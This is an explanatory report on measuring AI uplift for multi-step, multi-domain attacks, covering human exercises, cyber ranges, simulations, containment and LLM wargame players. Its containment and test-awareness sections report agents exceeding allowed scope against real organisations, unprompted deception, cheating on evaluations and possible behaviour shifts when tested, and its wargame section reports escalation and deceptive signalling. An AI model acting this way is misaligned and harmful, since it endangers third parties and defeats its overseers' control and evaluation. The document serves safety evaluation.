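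Research on coding agents (AI systems that write software) offers a similar scale. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports that agents write when they meet a fault they can't fix and must ask a person for help. A report was rated sufficient if the recipient could act at once, partial if the recipient would need clarification, and otherwise insufficient. About 74% were sufficient and the rest partial. A language model judged the reports by reading them, so nobody tested whether a person could have continued the work from them. A joint exercise should require the receiver to do so.

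Some handoffs fail because of what the receiver does. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes models that repeat an operation even though the message they received correctly records it as done. To distinguish these failures from those caused by the attacking team, organisers should keep a copy of what the team handed over and log what the receiver did next. If the receiver ignored necessary information that was in the handover, the failure should not be attributed to the attacking team.

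Receivers also differ in what they can use. In one set of runs in *Handoff Debt* (2026), a coding model that took over interrupted tasks solved 45% of them with summary notes and 35% with only the files. A different model solved 32% with notes and 39% without. Each figure comes from only 31 runs, so the gaps amount to two or three tasks and may be due to chance. Still, having the same receivers judge every team is safer.

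### What to record

Completion is the main measure, but it doesn't explain how the AI system helped or why a team failed. Four others are worth recording.

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The receiver uses the work without repair | A lenient receiver accepts anything |
| Time | Hours from the starting material to accepted work | A fast team may have skipped its checks |
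| Errors carried forward | Known mistakes in the starting material that survive to the end | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Requests for outside help | Log of questions to the control cell | Some players are too proud to ask |
| AI's share of the connecting work | Share of necessary decisions that came from the AI | The team might have managed without it |

The last measure, the share of handoff decisions that the AI supplied, needs the most preparation. Before play, specialists from both domains could list perhaps ten decisions that the handoff requires, and afterwards two people could go through the logs and mark who supplied each one. If the AI supplied seven of the ten, but teams without it got nine right by themselves, the AI mostly saved effort. The share can therefore explain a difference in completion between teams with and without the AI, but it can't replace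 measuring that difference.

The result also depends on how well people use the system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, draws on interviews with people who know such studies. Many had seen participants use the AI less than researchers expected, and some had seen them overuse it. In some studies, researchers therefore train all participants in AI tools at the start. Organizers of a joint exercise should do the same before deciding which teams get the system.

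*AgentAsk* (2025) classifies failed handoffs into four types, based on 824 annotated errors between cooperating AI agents. Corrupted intermediate results made up 37% of the errors, missing content 29%, ambiguous references 27%, and mismatches between the task and the receiver's abilities 7%. The proportions may differ for people, but the categories are still useful because an AI system could plausibly fix an ambiguous reference more easily than supply data that nobody has.

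### From single steps to the whole chain

The probability that a chain succeeds is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second step given that the first succeeded, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The fictional attack has seven steps, four tasks and three handoffs. Suppose that each task succeeds 70% of the time and each handoff 50%, provided the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of completing everything is then

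0.7⁴ × 0.5³ = 0.240 × 0.125 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

Now suppose an AI system does nothing for the four tasks but raises each handoff to 80%:

0.7⁴ × 0.8³ = 0.240 × 0.512 ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

The attack has become four times as likely to succeed. Tests in cyber, biology, influence and finance would each still show 70%, so a developer who relied on them would conclude that the new model had changed nothing.

### How many teams an exercise needs

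An exercise with few teams can easily miss a difference of this size. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of teams needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%. For the whole chain, at 3% and 12%, the formula gives about 125 teams in each group, and a slightly more careful version gives nearly 130. For a single handoff, at 50% and 80%, the two versions give 36 and about 40. The whole chain needs more teams because hardly any of them finish. With 40 teams in each group, organisers could expect one complete attack without the AI and five with it, and they could hardly rule out luck.

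*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about AI. That would raise the number of teams needed in each group to about 66 for one handoff and 216 for the chain. This rate makes sense for a result that might delay a model's release, but few organisers could recruit the more than 400 teams of specialists needed to test the chain.

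All these numbers depend on predicting the success rates correctly. When Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial, they expected 18.8% of novices without AI and 40.4% with it to complete the core tasks, which would have given them 90% power with about 75 people in each group. Far fewer succeeded, which cut the trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds to about 36%. A pilot with a few teams at each handoff would be an inexpensive precaution, because organisers learn very little from a handoff that almost nobody completes.

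*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats such studies as descriptive work that need not aim for statistical power, though it describes larger studies as preferable. Researchers watch participants directly to learn how people and AI systems interact. This approach is reasonable for a first joint exercise, because ten closely observed teams could show where people get stuck and what they ask the AI. But if those teams showed no difference in completion, a developer shouldn't report that as evidence of no uplift.

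### Starting in the middle

The smaller test is possible only if every team reaches the handoff. Organisers can arrange this with a staged start, in which they give teams the earlier steps already completed and let them begin at a chosen point. The fixed task in which every team turns the same false outbreak data into a story is a staged start at the second handoff.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. The experiment keeps an instruction to stop fixed, changes only how it reaches the next agent, and compares each version with a matched control. When the agent received the instruction directly, no part of it was lost in any of 120 trials. When a plan or deadline came before it, a model that audited the handoffs found a loss in 28% of trials. Since the earlier work was identical, the loss must have come from the handoff.

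A staged start also keeps the comparison fair. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to succeed at some tasks before attempting others, so those who reached a later task were no longer a random sample of their group. The same would happen in a full run of the fictional attack. If the AI system helped weak teams complete the first handoff, those teams would then struggle at the second and could make the AI group look worse there.

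The starting point needs to be chosen with care. In *AgentBaton* (2026), a capable model begins a task and a cheaper one takes over at a set checkpoint. In one software task, the cheaper model failed when it took over 45% of the way through but succeeded when it took over at 60%, by which time the capable model had fixed a fault in how the program handled file names. A starting package for people can reveal just as much of the solution. Zhang and colleagues suspected that supplying the standard paper on a technique had turned a search task into an interpretation task. If the package in the fictional case included a note on what journalists find newsworthy, it would make part of the connection for everyone, and the AI system would seem less useful than it is.

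Teams in a staged start also get error-free material. In a real attack, one team's flawed output becomes the next step's input, and small errors can accumulate until the last handoff has no chance of succeeding. Organisers can reproduce some of this by giving later teams the actual work of earlier ones, including its flaws.

The steps also depend on each other through the skill of the teams that carry them out. Suppose half the teams are strong and complete any handoff 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and complete it 10% of the time. In staged starts, each handoff would have a 50% success rate, and multiplying the three rates would give 12.5%. But strong teams complete all three handoffs 73% of the time and weak teams almost never do, so the true average is about 36%. With the four tasks included, the chance of a complete attack is nearly 9% instead of 3%. Multiplying underestimates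 the chance because it applies the average rate for all teams to later handoffs, which mostly strong teams would reach.

To detect this, the same teams could play all three handoffs, each from a fresh start and in random order. The organisers would then count how many teams completed all three. A few full runs would be a useful but rough further check for accumulated errors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

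### Does the AI replace a missing colleague?

If teams with the AI system do better than teams without it, the AI may have connected the domains, or it may just have helped everyone write faster. To find out which, organisers can vary the team as well as the AI. Half the teams would consist of three network specialists, and the other half of a network specialist, an epidemiologist and a press officer. A random half of each type would get the AI. The results at one handoff might look like this.

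| Team | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three network specialists | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Mixed specialists | 65% | 75% | 10 points |

In this example, network specialists with the AI do almost as well as mixed teams without it, so the AI has nearly made up for the missing colleagues. If both kinds of team had gained 25 points, the AI would have been a good general assistant but not especially useful for connecting domains.

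*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a large experiment that used this design to study product development at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024, 791 employees developed product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Expert evaluators who didn't know which condition each idea came from scored the ideas, and each idea received more than three evaluations on average. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. So the AI added 0.37 for individuals but only about 0.15 for pairs. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI proposed more balanced solutions whatever their background.

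This is fairly good evidence that even an old model could supply some of what a colleague from another field would, but it isn't conclusive, because the AI's gain for pairs was too small to distinguish from chance, even with 241 pairs. The experiment also compared one person with two, so part of the pairs' advantage may have come from having a second person rather than a second field. To avoid this problem, all teams in a joint exercise should be the same size.

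According to the trial guidelines, testing whether AI helps one kind of team more than another takes about four times as many participants as testing for an overall effect. In the example above, confirming the 30-point gap between the two gains would take about 70 teams of each of the four kinds, or nearly 300 in all. Organisers who can't run that many could drop the mixed teams and compare network specialists with and without the AI, which would take only about 23 teams in each group. They would learn whether the AI helps specialists who lack a domain, but not whether it helps them more than it helps mixed teams.

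In either version, organisers should assign the AI to whole teams and keep the teams apart. If only one member had access, the AI's advice would reach the rest of the team within minutes.

### Scoring the work

The guidelines advise removing identifying details from the work and shuffling it before scoring, so that the receivers who judge each handoff don't learn which teams had the AI. The writing style may still reveal this, so organisers could also ask the receivers to guess which teams had it. If they guess much better than chance, their scores deserve less trust.

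At least two judges should score the same work independently, and the percentage of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading. If two epidemiologists each accept 10 of 100 sets of false data, but only two of those sets are the same, they give the same verdict on 84 sets. Two people who each accepted 10% at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a team succeeded would depend mainly on which epidemiologist scored its work. The guidelines suggest a minimum of 0.70 on one common measure of agreement between raters, with practice sessions beforehand so that judges apply the same standard.

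Partial success is common, and organisers have to decide in advance how to score it. For the main result, work that needs repair should count as a failure, because otherwise the attackers get credit for the receiver's skill. Partial success is still worth recording, and judges could do so using Chen and colleagues' three levels and the number of minutes of repair the work needed. They could also count the steps each team completed, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. These measures get more information from each team, but a system that improves many teams' work from useless to nearly usable hasn't yet produced a working attack.

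### Putting the results into a risk estimate

Risk models already split attacks into conditional steps, but most of their numbers come from expert opinion. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how often criminals would succeed at one step of an attack on a large company, given a baseline of 25% without AI. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks they were shown.

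*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger project by the same group, presents nine models of different cyberattacks. The group found no suitable benchmark for steps such as deceiving people, so they had to use scores from hacking tests instead. Handoffs into the influence domain also lack a suitable benchmark, and success rates measured in a joint exercise would be a clear improvement over such stand-in scores.

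Exercise results can be combined with the experts' estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a Bayesian network, which represents how each step depends on earlier ones, lets modellers update their estimates when red-team results arrive. Large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them, but updating a single handoff is simple. Suppose experts estimate that a handoff has a 60% chance of success with the AI, and the modellers give this estimate the weight of ten attempts, six of them successful. In the exercise, 12 of 40 teams succeed. The updated estimate is (6 + 12) ÷ (10 + 40), or 36%. With only five teams, the experts' estimate would have had more weight than the exercise results.

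Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of success by the number of attempts per year and the harm from each success. If ten groups a year tried the fictional attack and each success cost £5 million, the expected annual harm would be £1.5 million at a 3% probability of success and £6 million at 12%. A joint exercise provides only the probability. An AI system might also persuade twice as many groups to try, which would double the expected harm, but an exercise with recruited players can't measure that effect.

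The same paper proposes using such estimates to set common thresholds for AI companies. For biological risk, it found no test that both covers the whole chain and is accepted by several companies, and it lacks estimates of uplift at the stages most likely to stop an attacker. The proposed threshold would count uplift only at those stages, since a large gain at an easy stage barely changes the outcome. Organisers who want their results to count towards such a threshold should therefore choose the handoff where teams without AI fail most often, as long as some of those teams succeed.

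### Retries and other routes

So far each team has had one try at each handoff. Real attackers can often try again or take another route, and a fixed product then understates the risk. Suppose the attackers get up to three independent tries at each handoff but only one at each task.

| Success rate per try at a handoff | Whole chain with one try | Whole chain with up to three tries |
|---|---|---|
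| 50% (without AI) | 3% | 16% |
| 80% (with AI) | 12% | 23% |

Repeated tries raise the risk both with and without AI, but the AI's advantage falls from fourfold to about one and a half times, because repeated tries make up for much of the AI's help. An exercise that allows only one try can therefore understate the danger of the attack and overstate the AI's contribution to it.

However, assuming that tries are independent overstates the attackers' chances. Three network specialists who don't know what an outbreak looks like may make the same mistake three times, and a rejected set of data may alert the monitoring service. But Murray and Quarks's team note that a method that has worked once is more likely to work when attackers need it again. It is better to let teams retry within a time limit, record every try and end the run if the defenders become suspicious.

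The calculation is different when attackers have alternative routes. If they can start the rumour through the false data (50%) or by tipping off a newspaper (40%), and can attempt both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%. If failure on one route alerts the service and closes the other, they have to choose one, and their best chance is 50%. The nine cyber models distinguish these two situations, and Anterola and colleagues warn that treating a stage with several routes as a single obstacle underestimates the chance of success.

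An exercise may also test the wrong route. Suppose the AI doesn't help attackers who use false data but raises the success rate of the newspaper route from 40% to 80%. Attackers with the AI would switch to the newspaper route, but an exercise that supplied everyone with false data would show no uplift. Before setting the steps, organisers should let a few teams with the AI plan the attack in free play and see which route they choose.

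## Can an AI agent be tested on a whole attack chain in simulation?

Evaluators can already test an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own) on a complete attack against a simulated computer network. They can repeat the test dozens of times without recruiting human players, and the newest models have completed the attack on the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built. Simulated markets and social networks also exist, but whether an attack succeeds in them depends largely on the designers' assumptions about people.

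### How evaluators build a cyber range

AISI started by testing single skills. In a capture-the-flag task, for instance, an agent exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute chose automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release. But a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out, and separate tasks don't test whether an agent can complete such a sequence.

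Specialists build a cyber range for agents by setting up an isolated network of virtual computers and planting weaknesses in it, each leading to the next. The agent gets access to one machine and a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. A control program, or harness, passes the agent's commands to the machine and returns the results. Evaluators mark some steps as milestones so they can see how far an unsuccessful agent got. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time or tokens.

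AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a network of about 20 machines in four sections, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. The industrial range, Cooling Tower, models a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Neither network has active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms.

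### Results from April to December 2026

AISI first reported a complete solution of The Last Ones in April 2026. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results in May for a newer version of the same model. The latest results, which AISI released on 1 December, are from the third range, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None in 10 runs (16 steps on average) |
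| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
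| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs |

Each version had ten runs, so the rise from three solutions to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had solved that range before.

The failures are harder to interpret. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so it might have solved the scenario more often with a larger budget. On Cooling Tower, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, before reaching the control system, so their failures don't show whether they could attack industrial equipment. Starting them at the control system would have tested that directly.

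A staged start could also help explain why an agent stalls. AISI notes that a record of completed steps doesn't show whether the agent lacked a technical skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the agent can complete the step where it stalled when it starts there afresh, it probably lost track of the plan. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but for a model with this weakness they seem to overestimate it, because they don't reveal the weakness.

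Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no attack route planted by AISI. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

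A failure is harder to interpret when the network has no planted route, although a success is more impressive. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they were too weak or the network had no way in. In a multi-domain test this uncertainty would arise at every step, so designers should probably plant at least one route that they know works and leave the agent free to find others.

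### How well the results carry over to real networks

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help. The evidence supports this for a small network that nobody is watching. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responding to incidents, and no cloud services or real users. A set-up error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance.

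RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. Human defenders like those in Locked Shields could hardly staff a dozen 15-hour runs. Designers could instead end a run after the agent sets off a fixed number of alarms, such as five, but the result would then depend partly on that number.

Some evidence comes from real systems. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and one found a five-step route that an ordinary user could have used to reach other users' data. The model used less than £150 of tokens, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. This is only one case, but the skills involved resemble those that the ranges test, and the platform was not built as a target.

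Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less alarming results from a test suite that uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run, solved none of the suite's hardest challenges, rated "Elite". The model Irregular compared it with also solved none of these, but GPT-6 Astra did much better than that model on the easy, medium and hard challenges.

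Results also depend on the harness. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished breaking into a live network at first, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. Evaluators should try more than one harness before they report that a model can't complete a chain.

None of these tests measures uplift, because no human attackers took part. If an agent completes an intrusion alone, that suggests a person with little skill could use it to carry one out, provided they can access the model without its safeguards. An agent's failure doesn't rule out a successful attack, because a person could help it past the step where it got stuck.

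### Markets, social networks and laboratories

A cyber range runs real software on virtual machines, so a command works or fails for much the same reasons as it would outside the range. But simulated markets and social networks have to imitate people, using rules that designers write.

ABIDES, a market simulator that Byrd, Hybinette and Balch introduced in 2019, can run tens of thousands of artificial traders, and an exchange program matches their orders. Some traders buy and sell roughly at random, while others compare the price with their own estimate of the share's value. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2020) lists statistical regularities of real markets that can be used to check such simulators, such as the tendency of large price swings to cluster. A simulator that reproduces these regularities can give a fair idea of how a large order moves a price.

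Simulation gives much weaker evidence about how a rumour moves a price. In a typical ABIDES simulation, the designers supply the share's underlying value as a separate series of numbers, and the simulated traders receive imprecise readings of it. A rumour about a disease-monitoring service would have no effect unless the designers decided how far it should change that value or the traders' estimates of it.

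OASIS simulates X and Reddit with up to a million artificial users, each played by a language model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it and reproduced some broad patterns of real networks, such as how posts spread and how groups become more extreme. They also found that the artificial users followed the crowd more readily than people do, which would let a rumour spread too easily. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations of this type in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that researchers often judged them by whether the behaviour looked believable. That is a poor standard for estimating how many people would repeat a rumour.

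Evaluators can avoid some of this weakness by testing messages on people. AISI has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. These experiments directly measure how a person reacts, but not what happens after that person's friends hear the story.

For laboratory work, evaluators usually substitute a written task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols for chemistry and biology. Scores on such tasks may not predict success in the laboratory, where novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues gained no clear benefit from AI.

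Some biological work produces software, which evaluators can test directly instead of using a substitute. They can run the finished tool and see whether it works, much as they can see whether an attack works in a cyber range. For example, AISI has tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information.

### A linked environment for the fictional attack

The attack on the disease-monitoring service requires no laboratory, so designers could simulate all of it on computers. They would connect four parts and give the agent only the attackers' final goal. Each part would pass on whatever the agent produced, including its mistakes.

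| Part | What it passes on | What determines success |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the service's network | Outbreak records as the agent left them | Mostly the agent, because real software accepts or rejects its commands |
| Outbreak analysis | An alert or no alert | The service's alarm rule and the designers' view of how carefully staff check |
| Social network | How many users repeat the agent's story, and when | The designers' rules for artificial users |
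| Market | Prices and the agent's profit or loss | The designers' rules for how traders react to news |

CSIS's war game also combined transport, cyber operations and misinformation in one environment, but the agent only had to allocate tokens. In this simulation, the agent would have to create the false records and write the story, and specialists could examine both afterwards. If an alarm program accepted the records but an epidemiologist judged them absurd, the epidemiologist could overrule the program.

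A shared clock would connect the parts of the simulation. Simulated weeks can pass in minutes, so the rumour would have time to affect prices, which it wouldn't have in a two-day exercise with people. But designers would have to decide how much simulated time the agent's work takes. If it took almost none, the agent could answer the service's denial before any artificial user had read it.

A small change in the assumptions about the simulated social network can determine whether a rumour spreads widely, even if the agent writes the same story. Suppose the network has 100,000 users, 100 of them start the rumour, and everyone who repeats it shows it to 20 others. If 4% of those readers repeat it, each user who repeats the rumour recruits 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 others on average, and the rumour dies out after about 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 people have repeated it. If 6% repeat it, each recruits 1.2 others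 on average, and in a standard epidemic model nearly a third of the network ends up repeating it.

Designers could measure the sharing rate by showing the story to recruited readers. To distinguish 4% from 6% with the usual 80% power, they would need about 1,900 readers for each of the two versions. Readers might also say they would share a story that they would ignore at home. A cheaper option is to run the simulation at many plausible sharing rates and report the rates at which each agent's rumour spreads widely. An agent that succeeds across most of the range is more worrying than one that needs unusually credulous users.

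Comparing two agents in the same simulation is more reliable than estimating the real risk, because many of the designers' errors affect both agents. The comparison can still mislead if one agent exploits a quirk of the simulation. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a linked environment, an agent might discover that simulated users repeat any post containing a particular phrase, so people should read the record of each apparent success before counting it.

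### Containment

If an agent can reach the outside world, every domain designers add to a simulation gives it more ways to cause harm. Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) that in July 2026, OpenAI models under cyber evaluation reached an outside company's systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case from the same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to match the resources of a human attacker, so they hadn't broken out of the test environment. Some of their actions were attempts to deceive people, which nobody had told them to do. These attempts failed, but they show that an agent in a cyber test can move into influence by itself,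 so designers can't rely on a test's official domain to limit what an agent will try.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, because faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed within the rules. Such measures are still needed with newer models. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

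A linked environment should have no outside connection by default. Designers could put copies of the necessary software and reference pages inside it, along with the whole social network and market. They should use fictional names so that a leaked story would not damage a real health service or move a real share price. An agent without the internet can't look up everything a real attacker could, so the test may understate its abilities. That loss of realism is clearly worth accepting when the agent is instructed to spread false news of an outbreak.

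Runs also need to be isolated from each other. RAND observed one model using the progress another model had made against a target, and in AISI's incident later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind. If testers don't rebuild the environment from a clean copy before each run, twelve runs may amount to one long attack instead of twelve separate tests.

### Models that recognise a test

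A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and took some precautions to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that recognizes the simulation could bias the results in either direction. It might hold back because it expects evaluators to restrict a dangerous system, and the test would then understate its ability. Or it might attack more boldly because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. AISI's analysis of the July incident gave mixed evidence, and AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Containment therefore can't depend on a model recognizing whether its actions are real.

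A linked environment would probably be easier to recognise as a simulation than a network alone. Artificial users may write alike, and a fictional health service has no history outside the files its designers invented. More convincing detail would help, but each invented staff member or old press statement could introduce an inconsistency.

Evaluators could estimate how an agent's belief that it is in a simulation affects its behavior by telling it so in a random half of the runs and saying nothing in the other half. A difference in success or willingness to attack would show that the belief matters. If they found no difference, they would still have to read the agents' records, because agents that were told nothing might have worked out that the scenario was simulated.

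## Can language models play the adversary and the responders?

Language models can fill every role in a text-based crisis exercise, from the attackers to the press office, and organisers can repeat the exercise hundreds of times. Organisers can reasonably use them to rehearse an exercise, fill minor roles and give responders an opponent to practise against. It is much less clear that the models decide as people would, and the evidence doesn't support using them to estimate how human attackers or responders would behave.

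### Setting up a model as a player

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an open-source program from IQT Labs. Each player is a language model that receives a persona (a written description of its role), a record of the game so far and a question about what it would do next. Organisers can keep information private by giving each player a different, incomplete record. In the fictional attack on the disease-monitoring service, for example, the press officer's record might include the rumour but not the network intrusion.

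Another model acts as the control cell. It receives both sides' plans and writes an account of what happens, which becomes part of the record. Players can describe any action they like. A person can take over any role, including the control cell's, through a web page.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more structured design for a nuclear crisis game. Each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. It picked the action from a list ranging from surrender to nuclear war. The model's record of its opponent's behaviour faded over time, except for major betrayals. Separating signals from actions lets organisers measure deception, which would be useful in an exercise where the adversary spreads rumours.

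Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas matter by simulating two leaders who claimed the same province. They ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once between two "doves", four times between a dove and a "hawk", and 14 times between two hawks. But the hawks' personas told them to pursue their goals even if it meant war, so the test mostly shows that models follow instructions.

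### The 2024 studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run simulated countries. Each simulation had eight countries and began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, according to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All the models escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

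In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of human experts and language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, 21 possible actions, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. They found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. This does not show that the models and experts chose those actions equally often.

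Describing every team member as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the models' choices. Hogan and Brennen's personas did make a difference, perhaps because they described goals rather than character traits. The simulated team members also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to discuss the options. This is a serious weakness for a joint exercise, where an attack may fail because one epidemiologist objects to data that everyone else has accepted.

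### Studies of newer models

Newer models have also escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 more models. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other or themselves. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. They made more than 600 choices and never picked any of the eight options for making a concession.

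GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because it escalated much further when time was running out. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from a similar crisis. Their model players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after the organisers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. One sentence in the briefing may therefore be enough to make a cautious adversary reckless. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

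*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that tested single decisions. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised this share for three of the models.

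Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of MBA students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Players had three to six options for each decision, so random choices would have matched the students 17–33% of the time, and the second-round agreement was no better than chance. However, apparently only one student group played each role, and a second group might not have agreed with the first much more often than the models did.

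### Working systems and plans

Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to run a tabletop exercise on an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. The answers were plausible, but Hogan and Brennen did not compare them with those of human players.

In cybersecurity, researchers have added models to Backdoors & Breaches, a card game in which defenders try to uncover four hidden stages of an attack. In an earlier program, AutoBnB, all-model teams uncovered all four stages in up to 36% of games. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) lets one person play with model teammates and a model tutor. Four graduate students tried it and said they would be more likely to use it than the physical cards, but the knowledge quiz was too easy to show whether they had learned anything.

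*GenWar Sim*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes a tool of the same name that connects a language model to AFSIM, a military simulation framework. Users enter a plan in ordinary language, and physics-based software works out the result. The language model therefore doesn't have to judge whether a missile hits its target, but there is no comparable physics for simulating a rumour. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced a GenWar Lab to support exercises for military decision-makers. Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) describes plans for the lab to open in 2026, with AI agents playing staff advisers or enemy leaders. These accounts describe features and intentions, which are not evidence that the agents behave like real advisers or leaders.

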